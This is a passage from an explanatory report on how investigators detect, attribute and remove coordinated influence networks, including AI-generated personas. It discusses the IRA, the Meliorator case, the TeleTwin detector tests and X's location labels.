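Journalists can still find operations, though there may be fewer employees to interview. AI companies have become a source of leads. Advertising records will help less against networks that only comment on other people's posts, since those networks have little reason to buy ads.

Leads that depend least on what accounts post, such as an FBI tip about a server or a payment, should remain most useful against AI-generated text. The 2025 closures reduced these leads the most, so investigators now rely more on methods that search public posts for signs of coordination.

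### How investigators map a network

The standard method measures how similar accounts are in what they share or when they share it, and connects those that are unusually similar. Pacheco and colleagues describe its general form in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021). The method first describes each account by a list of numbers, such as how often it posted each of a set of links. The table does this for three invented accounts and four links.

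| Account | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The usual measure is cosine similarity. For each pair of accounts, multiply the two counts for every link, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two accounts' "lengths". An account's length is the square root of the sum of its squared counts, which is 3 for A, 3 for B and 5 for C. Dividing by it stops accounts from looking alike just because they post a lot. The results are:

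- A and B: (2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 + 0×0) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89
- A and C: (2×0 + 1×0 + 2×3 + 0×4) / (3×5) = 6/15, or 0.40
- B and C: (2×0 + 2×0 + 1×3 + 0×4) / (3×5) = 3/15, or 0.20

Because the counts are never negative, the score runs from 0 (no links in common) to 1 (the same links in the same proportions). A and B look connected. C shares only Link 3 with them, and that could be a news story that thousands of people posted. Analysts usually give such popular links less weight.

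The next step is to discard similarities that could easily arise by chance. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers did this for 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 British election. They first selected the most influential users, then compared every pair, filtered the resulting network and sorted it into clusters. A later study counted users as coordinated if their connections were in the top 1 percent of similarity scores.

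Some selection was unavoidable, because comparing all of the almost 1.2 million users in the data would have taken about 700 billion comparisons. But choosing influential users leaves out accounts with few followers, including most of the reply networks that OpenAI has described. A cutoff at the top 1 percent also always returns some accounts, whether or not anyone is running an operation.

People then have to inspect the clusters, because coordinated accounts may be genuine. Fans, activists and party members post the same links at the same time, sometimes by arrangement. Di Marco and colleagues say their British data can show coordination but not whether the accounts were authentic. Twitter wrote in 2017 that coordination among accounts run by people was harder to identify than automation, with a much higher risk of silencing legitimate activity.

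Similarity networks did well on operations that platforms had already removed. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2024), Luceri and colleagues tested them on 49 million tweets from six countries, using accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed operations. The usual filtering techniques worked inconsistently across campaigns. A model trained on several kinds of similarity did better, and more than 95 percent of the accounts it flagged belonged to an operation.

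These results are weaker evidence about operations that no platform has found. The researchers had to treat Twitter's removals as the right answers, and Twitter was most likely to remove the accounts that were easiest to detect. The tests also covered operations that reused a lot of material, as the IRA's quota-driven staff did.

A network without that habit would escape this method. In the example above, suppose that B promotes the same stories but through its own links, which neither A nor C posts. Every product in the calculation for A and B now includes a zero, so their score falls from 0.89 to 0, even though a reader would see two accounts pushing the same message. If the X accounts for LKM Company's fake news sites each linked only to their own site, comparing links would not connect any of them.

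The same thing happens when investigators compare text and a model words every post differently. They could compare something else, such as which posts the accounts reply to, because those can match even when the comments vary. That might help against reply networks, although genuine critics and admirers also reply to the same posts.

### Testing the detectors against generated text

Researchers rarely know for certain which accounts belong to an operation, so they cannot easily tell how much a detector misses. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) addressed this problem in *TeleTwin* by planting their own campaigns in real data. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 on 195 public Telegram channels, which are feeds that one publisher broadcasts to subscribers. Many of the channels covered Israel's wars with Hamas and Iran.

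The researchers then had an open-weight model write posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels and added the posts to the dataset, without publishing anything on Telegram. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and had ten ordinary posts a day about that day's headlines. In most campaigns, each channel also had four posts a day that pushed a fictional story, such as a claim that a made-up relief group was diverting aid convoys. Some campaigns used vaguer rumors with no distinctive names.

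Across 20 versions, the researchers varied whether the channels copied a post word for word, paraphrased it, split it between English and Russian, or restated it in each channel's own voice. They also varied the timing, the use of shared links, and the number of posts. They generated each version three times and got consistent results.

The table compares five kinds of detector. Each score is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

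| What the detector looks for | Best results | Worst results |
|---|---|---|
| The same text within an hour | Perfect on copied posts | 0.36 to 0.53 on paraphrased posts |
| The same link within an hour | Perfect when channels shared a link | Uninformative without one |
| Posts in the same two-minute periods | 0.95 to 0.97 when channels posted within five minutes of each other | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread posts over six hours |
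| Similar wording within six hours | 0.86 to 0.93 on paraphrased stories with distinctive names | 0.63 with only five channels |
| Similar meaning within six hours | 1.00 on every campaign with four story posts a day | 0.87 on a campaign with one a day |

Each of the first three detectors worked only on the habit it was designed to find, and an operator with a language model can avoid all three with almost no effort. Checking for similar wording was more useful, but its scores also fell to between 0.74 and 0.80 for vague rumors, which contained no rare names for the channels to repeat.

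The meaning-based detector uses another model to turn each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the lists using the cosine formula from the example above, and counts two posts as a match if they score at least 0.85. Because the model handles both English and Russian, translating posts did not hide a campaign. This is the most encouraging result in the study, because a network can reword its posts but has to keep repeating its message to persuade people.

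The campaign can, however, repeat its message less often. When each channel posted a vague rumor only once a day, the meaning-based detector still scored 0.94 for paraphrased posts and 0.87 for posts in each channel's own voice. With up to 195 real channels in the data, a score of 0.94 leaves about 12 of them ranked above a typical campaign channel, and 0.87 leaves about 25. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found one campaign channel on average when the posts were paraphrased, and usually none when they were in each channel's own voice.

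Those real channels also tended to come from particular political groups. For the hardest campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80 percent of the campaign channels and counted how many real ones it wrongly flagged. The average was 16.6 percent, but the rate varied widely:

| Perspective of the real channels | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
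| Iran and its allies | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Most of the flagged channels relay the same sources, so their posts resemble each other without any secret arrangement. A different detector can flag a different group. During the Israel-Iran war, the detector that looks for similar wording flagged 62.5 percent of the Israeli channels, though that was only five of eight. A platform that removed accounts based on these scores alone would punish some communities far more than others, and which ones would depend on the detector it chose.

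The study's other experiment, a simulation of the Telegram channels, produced misleading results. In this "digital twin", as the researchers call it, a language model played 100 of the real channels and reacted to real news. The simulation was realistic in some ways, and the daily volume of posts about the conflict rose and fell much as it had in reality, even though nobody told the model that a war had started. But when the researchers planted campaigns in the simulation, every detector failed. The meaning-based detector, which had been perfect on similar paraphrased campaigns in the real data, scored about 0.6 and flagged more than half of the innocent channels.

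The main reason was that the simulated channels were too similar, because one model wrote for all of them in response to the same news. By the detector's measure, the typical simulated channel was about 40 times as similar to its neighbors as the typical real channel was. The campaign channels also published more ordinary posts than in the first experiment, which diluted the signal. Comparing meaning was the best method available on real data, but anyone who had run only the simulation would have concluded that it was useless.

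The failure may still matter in the future, because if many real channels come to rely on language models for their posts, genuine content could become more uniform and real campaigns harder to pick out. The researchers also found that simulated channels exposed to a campaign sometimes repeated its story in their own words, and that the detector then flagged some of them as members of the campaign. Real people may be less suggestible than a model playing a channel, but real Americans also repeated the IRA's themes.

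The results from real data have limits too. The planted channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use old accounts. The study also tested channels that broadcast, so it doesn't show how well any of these methods would find replies written on demand. Such replies are about whatever post they answer, so they probably vary more in meaning and make a shared message harder to see.

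### Detecting operators by behavior

Another approach looks at how accounts behave and ignores what they write. Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*, tested it on 12,064 Reddit users, 99 of whom Reddit had linked to the IRA. They treated each user's history between 2015 and 2018 as a series of choices, such as starting a thread, commenting on someone else's or replying to a comment. From these they estimated how likely each user was to make each choice, given how others had recently responded. They then trained software to tell IRA accounts from ordinary users by those likelihoods alone.

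Given an account's full history, the best behavioral version scored 94.9 percent, compared with 91.2 percent for software that read the users' text. The score, macro-F1, combines how many IRA accounts the software caught with how often it was wrong, and gives IRA accounts and ordinary users equal weight. The gap between behavior and text was much larger for new accounts. After three actions, the simplest behavioral version scored 91.4 percent and the text-based software 74.2 percent. IRA accounts often began by starting several threads in quick succession, while most newcomers began by replying in existing threads.

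The timing of the IRA's posts was also unusual. Its accounts posted again within a minute 25.2 percent of the time, about twice as often as ordinary users, and were more than three times as likely to go silent for over 72 hours. Their activity peaked between 12:00 and 14:00 Universal Time, which is early morning in the United States. Schneider and colleagues interpret this as an effort to influence the day's discussions from the start. But it was mid-afternoon in St. Petersburg, so the peak may reflect office hours as much as strategy.

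The method still worked well when records were incomplete or altered. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the actions with random ones, the simplest version's score fell by only one percentage point, and with 40 percent replaced it was still 90.9. But random errors are a mild test, because an operator who knew what investigators were looking for would change the most revealing habits first.

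The IRA's Reddit accounts tended to avoid conversation, which helped give them away. Of the 99 accounts, 50 mostly started threads and 31 mostly commented directly on other people's threads. Both groups almost never replied to comments. The other 18 behaved much more like ordinary users, though they still replied less. A network built around generated replies would not avoid conversation in this way.

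Behavior can still be useful evidence, because a network of accounts that reply constantly may have odd habits of its own. But investigators would need examples of such networks to learn those habits, which may differ from one platform to another. On Twitter, for instance, new IRA personas replied to strangers more than established ones did. The study shows that the IRA's office routine was visible in its accounts' behavior, but no one has tested whether software-run personas are as easy to recognize.

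If they are, operators could make their personas behave more like ordinary users, but more of their activity would then have to be harmless posts and conversation. The quiet campaigns in TeleTwin involved a similar trade-off, as they were hard to find partly because they posted so little. Detection that forces an operation to promote its message less is useful even if it never finds the accounts. The operator could compensate with more accounts, but those still cost money.

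### The base-rate problem

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fake accounts are rare. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector finds 80 percent of the fakes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine accounts. It will flag 400 fake accounts and 995 genuine ones, so only 29 percent of the flagged accounts will be fake.

The rate of false alarms therefore matters more than the share of fakes found. The meaning-based detector in TeleTwin wrongly flagged at most 0.3 percent of real channels when campaigns posted their story four times a day. At that rate, the same 100,000 accounts would produce about 300 false positives alongside the 400 fakes, and 57 percent of the list would be correct. At the 16.6 percent it reached on the hardest quiet campaign, there would be about 16,500 false positives, and only about one suspect in 42 would be fake. (These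 figures assume that results from 195 Telegram channels would carry over to ordinary accounts, so they are only a rough guide.)

A good lead makes this problem much smaller. If a tip or a seed account narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts, 200 of them fake, the detector with the 1 percent error rate would find 160 of the fakes and wrongly flag only eight real people, so 95 percent of the accounts it flagged would be fake. Losing the FBI's tips therefore does harm beyond the few networks they led to directly, because platforms without leads have to search everyone, which is where detectors make most of their mistakes.

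Investigators can also run a second test on the suspects. If it has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, it would keep 320 of the 400 fakes in the original example and only about 10 of the 995 genuine accounts, so about 97 percent of the remaining suspects would be fake. But two tests that both rely on content would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as flagging news aggregators for relaying the same stories. The second test should use evidence that does not depend on what the accounts post, such as the devices, internet addresses and phone numbers behind them.

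## Attributing a network from its technical infrastructure

Whoever runs a fake account has to register it, connect to the internet and sometimes pay for advertising or servers. Each step leaves records with a company, whatever the account posts. Investigators use these records, known as infrastructure evidence, to link accounts and to support attribution, the judgment of who runs an operation. Attribution is much harder. Patrick Warren, a Clemson University economist who studied the IRA, told Bloomberg News in *Twitter revises data on Russian trolls and 2017 activity* (2019) that coordinated activity is relatively easy to identify, but that "it's hard to attribute it to a particular actor", even with Twitter's internal data.

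### What the records can show

The most basic record is the internet address, a number that websites use to identify a visitor's internet connection. Platforms log it when someone signs in. The table lists the main kinds of record and their weaknesses.

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | The internet provider and rough location behind a login | The platform; the provider knows the customer | Many mobile customers may share one address |
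| Rented server or VPN | Accounts that connect through the same machine | The hosting or VPN company | Unrelated customers may use the same server |
| Email address, phone number or web domain | Accounts that one person registered, and sometimes that person's name | Email and phone companies, domain sellers | The name may be false or stolen, or belong to a reseller |
| Payment | Who bought ads, servers or domains | Banks, payment companies, merchants | The payer may use a stolen identity; the recipient may be innocent |
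| Device | Accounts that someone runs from one phone or computer | The platform | Families, offices and marketing agencies share computers |
| Posting software | Accounts that publish through the same app | The platform | Popular apps have many unrelated users |

When someone uses a VPN, the platform logs the address of the VPN's computer instead of the user's. The company that rents out that computer may still know who paid for it and where the customer connected from. A platform cannot compel the company to share this, but investigators can ask for it with a court order. If the customer connected from another rented server, investigators can then ask the company that rents out that one.

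A trace shared by two accounts is stronger evidence of a common operator when fewer other people could have left it. Two accounts probably have the same operator if they connect through one private server, but probably not if they only share a mobile network.

### How prosecutors traced the IRA's personas

According to the US Department of Justice's 2018 indictment, Sergey Polozov, who managed the IRA's IT department, oversaw the purchase of American servers that hid the organization's location. Employees connected to the servers through VPNs and registered hundreds of email accounts with American providers under false names. The servers and email accounts both left records with companies, and US courts can order those companies to hand them over.

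The IRA needed better disguises to move money. Prosecutors alleged that it used the personal details of six real Americans, mostly Social Security numbers and birth dates, to open accounts at a US bank and at PayPal. It also bought fake driver's licenses. PayPal used bank account numbers to verify customers, so the IRA bought those too. The indictment lists 14 fraudulent account numbers from six banks. IRA staff obtained the numbers between June 2016 and March 2017 using 11 email addresses.

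One of the sellers was Richard Pinedo, a Californian who ran a website called Auction Essistance and pleaded guilty to identity fraud in February 2018. The indictment mentions only "online sellers". Pinedo did not know that some of his customers worked for the IRA, according to Mueller's report. Even an operation with a large budget depended on a small outside supplier, and such suppliers may keep records of what each customer bought.

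The clearest links came from email addresses and identities that the IRA reused. On June 4, 2016, it sent press releases for a "March for Trump" rally in New York from a persona's email address. Twelve days later it used the same address to obtain a bank account number. On August 2 it opened bank and PayPal accounts with the details of a real person, whom prosecutors call T.W., and began emailing Florida activists under T.W.'s name. In both cases, investigators could trace a message that Americans had received to a financial account.

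The IRA used some of the PayPal accounts to pay for Facebook ads, or for buttons, flags and banners for rallies. Others received money from American merchants and social media sites, which typically paid the IRA $25 to $50 a post to advertise on popular pages such as "Blacktivist". The IRA deleted email accounts after press reports in 2014 and 2015, and destroyed more evidence in 2017, but it could not delete the records that banks and customers held.

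These records connect personas with payments, but they would not have shown which employee was using a persona. To identify employees, prosecutors seem to have relied on material from inside the company. They knew employees' job titles and the contents of performance reviews, and they quoted an email in which Irina Kaverzina told a relative that she had created "all these pictures and posts". They also identified Dzheykhun Aslanov, who headed the American department, as the listed director of a company that moved Prigozhin's money to the IRA.

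The indictment accuses Aslanov, Kaverzina and two colleagues of identity theft but does not explain how investigators tied each of them to the stolen identities. CyberScoop's *Indictments reveal how Russia's 2016 election information warfare worked* noted at the time that prosecutors had not disclosed how they collected their evidence. An outside reader can trace a persona to a bank account, but must largely trust the prosecutors' link between that account and an employee.

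Searching the same records for anyone who received messages or payments from the IRA would also turn up innocent people. By August 2016 the IRA had a list of more than 100 real Americans its personas had contacted, with notes on their politics and what it had asked them to do. It wired money to some of them, including one who built a cage for a rally in Florida.

### Attributions that were uncertain or wrong

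On July 31, 2018, Facebook removed 32 pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram whose operators had hidden their identities. The operators had used VPNs and internet phone services, and had paid third parties to buy their ads. Facebook found no Russian internet addresses, although the IRA accounts it removed in 2017 had sometimes used them. Two direct links to the IRA both involved a page called "Resisters". A known IRA account had shared one of the page's events, and a known IRA account had been an administrator of the page for seven minutes.

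Facebook declined to say that the IRA was responsible. Sharing an event is weak evidence, because the IRA promoted real activists' events as well as its own. The administrator link is much stronger, since someone with control of the page had to grant that access. But the access lasted only seven minutes, which could mean that an IRA employee used the wrong account, or that a genuine activist added a stranger and then reconsidered. Facebook did not have to decide which, because the accounts broke its rules on misrepresentation whoever ran them.

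Twitter was less cautious with some of the accounts in its public IRA archive, and in February 2019 it withdrew 228 of them because it now believed that a different network, in Venezuela, had run them. Bloomberg News reported that they resembled IRA accounts in several ways, and that their creators had used the same relatively obscure phone provider. But even an obscure provider can have many customers. If it served one in 10,000 of the platform's roughly 330 million monthly users at the time, 33,000 accounts would match, about nine times as many as the IRA ever ran on Twitter.

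The correction reduced the IRA's known Twitter accounts from 3,841 to 3,613. Most of the 228 removed accounts had appeared in mid-2017 and posted links to a website called ReportSecret. Because of them, researchers thought the IRA's Twitter activity had surged that year. Bloomberg had reported that articles of this kind made up as much as 95 percent of the IRA's English-language tweets in October 2017, and the Senate Intelligence Committee had displayed the surge at a hearing. According to the Clemson researchers, there was no such surge. The Senate's two audits predate the correction, so their Twitter totals include these accounts. The single Venezuelan address in the supposed IRA registration data may have been an early sign of the mistake.

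According to ASPI, an Australian research institute, Twitter removed 764 accounts located in Venezuela in January 2019 and compared their behavior to that of potential IRA accounts. By June, Twitter had found 33 more accounts connected with that group and now thought a company originating in Venezuela was responsible. Twitter did not name the company or say who had hired it.

Investigators can express such doubts as levels of confidence. US intelligence agencies use high, moderate and low confidence. These levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, so a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Platforms have no common scale. In June 2019, Twitter said it would remove accounts that broke its rules even if it did not know who ran them, but would publish a set of accounts as state-backed only if it found "clear, verifiable associations" with a state-affiliated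 actor. It also warned outside researchers that an account's stated location, its content, how often it posted and which accounts it followed were not enough to attribute it to a state.

It helps to give a separate confidence level for each part of a claim. In July 2018, Facebook could be very confident that the 32 pages and accounts had misled people about who ran them, less confident that they were connected to the IRA, and even less confident that the Russian government had any role.

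A wrong public attribution is hard to undo. Articles and datasets that rely on it stay in circulation, and investigators may stop looking for the real operator. A false attribution can also discredit activists who unknowingly worked with a fake page. The "Resisters" page had helped organize a protest against a white nationalist rally in Washington, and genuine organizers objected when Facebook deleted the event. Mistakes also make it easier for governments to dismiss correct attributions.

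### Meliorator and generated personas

In 2024, US investigators used records like these to trace Meliorator, a program that generated personas and ran their accounts on X. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*, a senior editor at the Russian state broadcaster RT led its development. An officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, later gained access through a "private intelligence organization" that the officer had set up with the Kremlin's approval.

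The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), which Canadian and Dutch agencies helped write, describes how Meliorator worked. An operator chose a type of persona, and the program filled in a location, political views and a biography. It also generated profile photos with AI. The developers called these identities "souls" and the accounts' scripted actions "thoughts".

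The FBI began with a tip from another US agency, which identified two RT employees. Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They’ve Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* and Voice of America's *Russia falsely denies ties with AI-operated disinformation bot farm on X* follow the rest of the investigation through the FBI's affidavit:

1. X gave the FBI the email addresses behind suspect accounts, many of which used unfamiliar web domains.
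2. The domains came from a seller in Arizona. Its records led to a supposed resident of Lithuania who did not exist and had connected through a Lithuanian VPN.
3. The buyer had also checked email without the VPN, which revealed a location in Moscow.
4. Google's records led from an associated account to its recovery address, the backup that a user gives in case of a lost password. That address had a recovery address of its own, which someone had created in December 2015.
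5. The phone number on the oldest account belonged to one of the two RT employees in the original tip.

The FBI identified 968 accounts, 922 of which had registered with one domain and 46 with another. None of these steps depended on the wording of a post, so they would have worked equally well if a better model had written every message. The server records in the advisory also link the two domains. Both used the same server in the second half of 2023, and both moved to the same new one within three days of each other in January 2024. (The agencies still advised platforms to investigate the listed addresses before blocking them.)

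The FBI also seized the two domains that had served as evidence. Meliorator used them to receive email for its accounts, so the seizure cut off the mail servers that the software used to register new accounts. X suspended the accounts it had not already removed.

Meliorator is good evidence that infrastructure can expose generated personas, but it was a fairly easy test. The FBI knew whom to look for before it examined the technical records, and much of the attribution depended on one careless login. The network also used its own email domains, an unusual feature that its accounts shared. Its reach seems to have been small, since one of the two accounts whose posts appear in the affidavit had 23 followers. The software could answer direct messages but generally avoided doing so, to limit the need to respond in real time, which made the operation different from the networks that used ChatGPT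 to write replies.

The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti said that the accusation came with "no evidence whatsoever", and RT's press office responded with a joke about gardening. No court has tested the FBI's account, but it gives readers much more detail to assess than Twitter's brief explanations did.

### Posting software as evidence

Operators of many accounts often publish through an application programming interface (API), which lets software use a platform directly. Until X removed the information, tweet data included the name of the app that had sent each tweet. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) used these app names to study 43 operations that Twitter had taken down between 2018 and 2021. They kept 496 of 3,877 apps, excluding personal apps with few users and very common ones such as Twitter's own. The remaining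 apps had sent 21 million tweets from 8,597 accounts.

Private tools were the most revealing. One group of 139 IRA accounts posted with an app called "masss post5", and another group of 58 used "masss post4". The groups had no accounts in common, but both spread the IRA's hoax about an explosion at a Louisiana chemical plant. Pote and colleagues suggest that the IRA separated them to make detection harder. If so, the numbered app names still linked them. They also found five apps that operated through only 12 IRA accounts, all of them retweeting a mix of genuine news and fake local news outlets. Activity on four of these apps rose and fell together hour by hour, which suggests that one operator controlled them.

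Governments have also commissioned such tools. *#TrollTracker*, by DFRLab, a research group that investigates online influence operations, describes an app that helped supporters of Venezuela's government automate their retweets.

Shared use of commercial software is much weaker evidence. A Turkish group of accounts and a Russian one both used Hootsuite, a popular tool for scheduling posts, but had no other overlap. Similarly, IRA and Venezuelan accounts both used a service that automatically posts news articles. Some apps also act without their users' knowledge. When Pote and colleagues connected a test account to one of a family of online games, the game made the account follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts. An investigator could mistake a player of such a game for a willing participant.

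The study's most ambitious claim is that several governments' operations may have rented the same posting service. It found 48 apps whose names all began with "erased" followed by a number, in campaigns linked to 12 places including Russia, China and Saudi Arabia. Some of these apps appeared in several campaigns, and one appeared in 11. Pote and colleagues consider a shared supplier likely but could not confirm it, because the apps no longer exist. A simpler explanation may be that Twitter labeled deleted apps "erased", in which case the matching names would not indicate a common owner. Even the app that appeared in 11 campaigns could have been an ordinary product that anyone could install.

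Pote and colleagues also measured how much this evidence helps to find accounts. They tested a detector on 26 campaigns, first with five other signals, such as shared links and synchronized posting, and then with app use added. The median score rose from 0.56 to 0.64, on the same scale as the TeleTwin scores, where 0.5 is guessing. The score improved in every campaign except one. But a detector that scores 0.64 makes far too many mistakes for a platform to rely on it to remove accounts. App records look more useful for checking suspected accounts than for finding them. X presumably still has these records, but outside researchers can no longer repeat the analysis.

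### X's location labels

In November 2025, X made some infrastructure evidence public through its "About this account" feature. The feature shows the country or region where X believes an account is based, any username changes and, in some cases, a warning that a VPN may have affected the location. Users quickly found prominent political accounts that appeared to be based abroad, although Fortune (2025) reported no evidence that foreign states were behind them.

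Some labels were wrong. The feature placed Hank Green, an American author and YouTuber, in Japan. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, blamed an older process for estimating locations, according to Social Media Today, and said the country of creation was wrong for some old accounts. X soon removed the country of creation altogether, Axios (2025) reported. Human Rights Watch's *X’s Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) criticized X for not explaining how it determines locations and warned that the labels could endanger journalists and activists who have fled their countries. Users can show a region instead of a country, but apparently cannot hide both.

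The labels seem to have discouraged some people from posing as Americans. *Location transparency reduces activity by accounts misrepresenting their location on X* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) studied 8,200 politically engaged accounts that had claimed to be in the United States, half of which X's label placed elsewhere. It compared how much the accounts posted in the seven weeks before the labels launched and the 14 weeks after. Accounts whose labels contradicted their claims posted 13.1 percent less relative to those whose labels matched.

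The decline was 29.2 percent for accounts that X labeled as based in Africa and 24.4 percent for those in Asia, but there was no clear change for those in Europe. Chuai and colleagues suggest that more of the accounts in Europe belonged to Americans who had actually moved there. Replies to US accounts fell by 10.3 percent. Average engagement with each post did not measurably change, perhaps because X puts the label on the profile page, which most readers never open.

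A mismatch is poor evidence of a political influence operation. Before the launch, accounts with a mismatch were no more partisan than the others, but posted more about cryptocurrency and more content that looked like scams. Forty-one of them were in Puerto Rico or the US Virgin Islands, so their claim to be in the United States was true. X labeled only one of the 4,100 as in Russia, though some others may have chosen to show only a region, and the sample was not designed to find Russian operations. A well-run network would also try to avoid a mismatch by connecting through American addresses, as the IRA did. Chuai and colleagues recommend treating a mismatch as a reason to look more closely, not as grounds for removal.

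### Where the trail ends

A residential proxy, which is a rented home internet connection, is a more effective disguise than a VPN server. The platform sees the address of a real household, which may not know that someone else is using its connection. Blocking the address could cut off that household, and blocking a whole provider would cut off thousands.

The proxy company may still have useful records. In a hacking case unrelated to influence operations, an FBI affidavit published by CyberScoop (2026) describes how agents obtained proxy addresses from the victims' logs and used them to find other accounts with similar targets at an American proxy provider. Investigators could use a platform's login records the same way in an influence case, as long as the proxy provider keeps records and is within a court's jurisdiction.

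Companies that sell anonymity try to prevent such attribution. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Russian actor linked to new media outlet targeting Moldova* (2025) traced the outlet's domain to a firm that registers websites for customers who want to stay hidden. Company registers may not reveal who is responsible either. CORRECTIV (2024), a German investigative newsroom, looked into a hosting company connected with Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that spreads links to fake news articles. The British register listed an 18-year-old Latvian as the company's owner. Reporters found signs that she might come from Russia, but could not establish whether she actually controlled the company.

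The early records of a bought account can mislead investigators, because the registration email, first device and original location may identify a previous owner or a dealer who has sold accounts to many customers. Two unrelated operations that bought from the same dealer could then look like one. Recent logins are better evidence of who runs the account now, but they can be missing if the new owner has barely used it.

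Networks run by contractors are the hardest to attribute, because accurate technical evidence may still not identify the client. The operator who used Claude to run more than 100 accounts served clients in several countries, so a shared device or server would have linked campaigns that had nothing else in common. Such a link can show that one contractor ran them all, but to learn who ordered each campaign, investigators need contracts, payments or internal messages, or in some cases the instructions the contractor gave to an AI model.

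## Removing accounts, and how quickly networks come back

A platform can remove a network before anyone has established who runs it. Facebook and Twitter did this several times with accounts that seemed connected to the IRA. Removal takes away an operator's followers but doesn't stop the operator from opening new accounts. People linked to the IRA kept returning between 2017 and 2020, but their later networks had much smaller audiences. That is encouraging for platforms facing operations that need followers, but a network that only comments under other people's posts has few followers to lose.

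### The record of removals

The table lists the main removals of accounts that platforms linked to the IRA, with varying confidence. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Date | Platform | Accounts and pages | Followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Facebook | about 470 | – | about $100,000, including Instagram |
| 2017 | Instagram | 133 | – | in the Facebook total |
| Late 2017 | Twitter | over 2,500 | – | – |
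| April 2018 | Facebook | 208 | 1.08 million | $167,000, including Instagram |
| April 2018 | Instagram | 65 | 493,000 | in the Facebook total |
| June 2018 | Twitter | over 1,000 | – | – |
| November 2018 | Facebook | 42 | 65,000 | $4,500 |
| November 2018 | Instagram | 99 | 1.25 million | none found |
| October 2019 | Instagram, plus one Facebook account | 51 | 246,000 | none reported |
| March 2020 (run from Ghana and Nigeria) | Facebook | 118 | 13,500 | $379, including Instagram |
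| March 2020 (same network) | Instagram | 85 | 265,000 | in the Facebook total |
| March 2020 (same network) | Twitter | 71 | – | – |
| August 2020 (Peace Data) | Facebook | 15, later revised down | 14,000 | – |
| Date not given | YouTube | 17 channels | – | – |

The first takedown missed a large part of the operation. Sandberg (2018), then Facebook's chief operating officer, told senators that the first 470 accounts and pages had spent about $100,000 on some 3,500 ads. The 273 that Facebook removed in April 2018 had spent $167,000 since January 2015, according to Meduza's *Facebook deleted hundreds of accounts linked to Russia's ‘troll factory’*. Facebook had first searched for interference in American politics, but most of the pages it removed in April were in Russian. About 488,000 of their followers were in Russia and 170,000 in Ukraine.

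The links to the IRA are less certain in the later rows. Gleicher (2019), in *Removing More Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Iran and Russia*, reported only "some links" between the October 2019 network and the IRA. Facebook had also declined to blame the IRA for the accounts it removed in July and November 2018. But Gleicher (2020), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Russia*, listed both sets of accounts among the activity Facebook had attributed to the IRA, without explaining what had changed.

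The Twitter figures for 2017 and 2018 come from DFRLab, which counted the accounts before Twitter decided that 228 of them belonged to a different operation. Reddit and Tumblr also confirmed that the IRA had used their sites, but DiResta and colleagues note that the Senate did not request data from either company, so the audits give no comparable totals.

Facebook published removal figures every month in 2020. That August, it counted 521 Facebook accounts, 72 Instagram accounts, 147 pages and 78 groups across all the networks it had removed. In August 2025, its parent company, Meta, announced a new format for its threat reports. By May 2026, it had listed two reports since the announcement, one from December 2025 on the second and third quarters of that year and one from March 2026 on the first half of 2026. The new reports also cover other harms, such as scams and drug trafficking. With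 so few reports, outside researchers may not learn about a network until its replacement has been running for months.

### Removing accounts for conduct or for content

Most IRA posts gave moderators little reason to delete them. DiResta and colleagues write that the vast majority were not hate speech, and that much of the material "wasn't even particularly objectionable". Removing a single page did the network little harm. Howard and colleagues found that after Facebook took down "Black Matters US" in August 2016, the IRA opened its "BM" page within days. The IRA posted more about black beauty and pride on the new page, apparently to avoid a second removal, and used it to send readers to its own website, which Facebook did not control. The operators bought Google ads for the site and used the group's Twitter account to accuse Facebook of "supporting white supremacy".

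From 2017, Facebook mostly removed such networks for their conduct, which it called coordinated inauthentic behavior, so genuine users could keep posting the same opinions. Facebook can also remove a network on this ground without knowing who runs it, as Stamos noted in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (2018).

In April 2018 Facebook went further and banned the IRA itself. Stamos wrote in *Authenticity Matters* that the company removed 273 accounts and pages solely because the IRA controlled them. Some promoted Russian culture and tourism. Others belonged to the Federal News Agency, a Russian media group with ties to the IRA. Russia's media regulator had accredited ten of the group's 16 or more publications. The group accused Facebook of political censorship and asked the Russian authorities to block the site.

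A ban on an organization stops it from returning with harmless posts, but the ban depends on correct attribution. It can also affect employees who don't know whom they work for. Facebook removed the network in Ghana and Nigeria partly because of its links to the banned IRA, and some of the local people who ran its accounts apparently didn't know about the Russian connection.

Account behavior is still the best ground for removing AI-generated personas. A model can easily write comments that break no content rule, but the accounts that post them still mislead people about who runs them. When each account posts only a few comments, investigators have less behavior to compare and find it harder to prove that the accounts work together.

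### Removing at once or watching first

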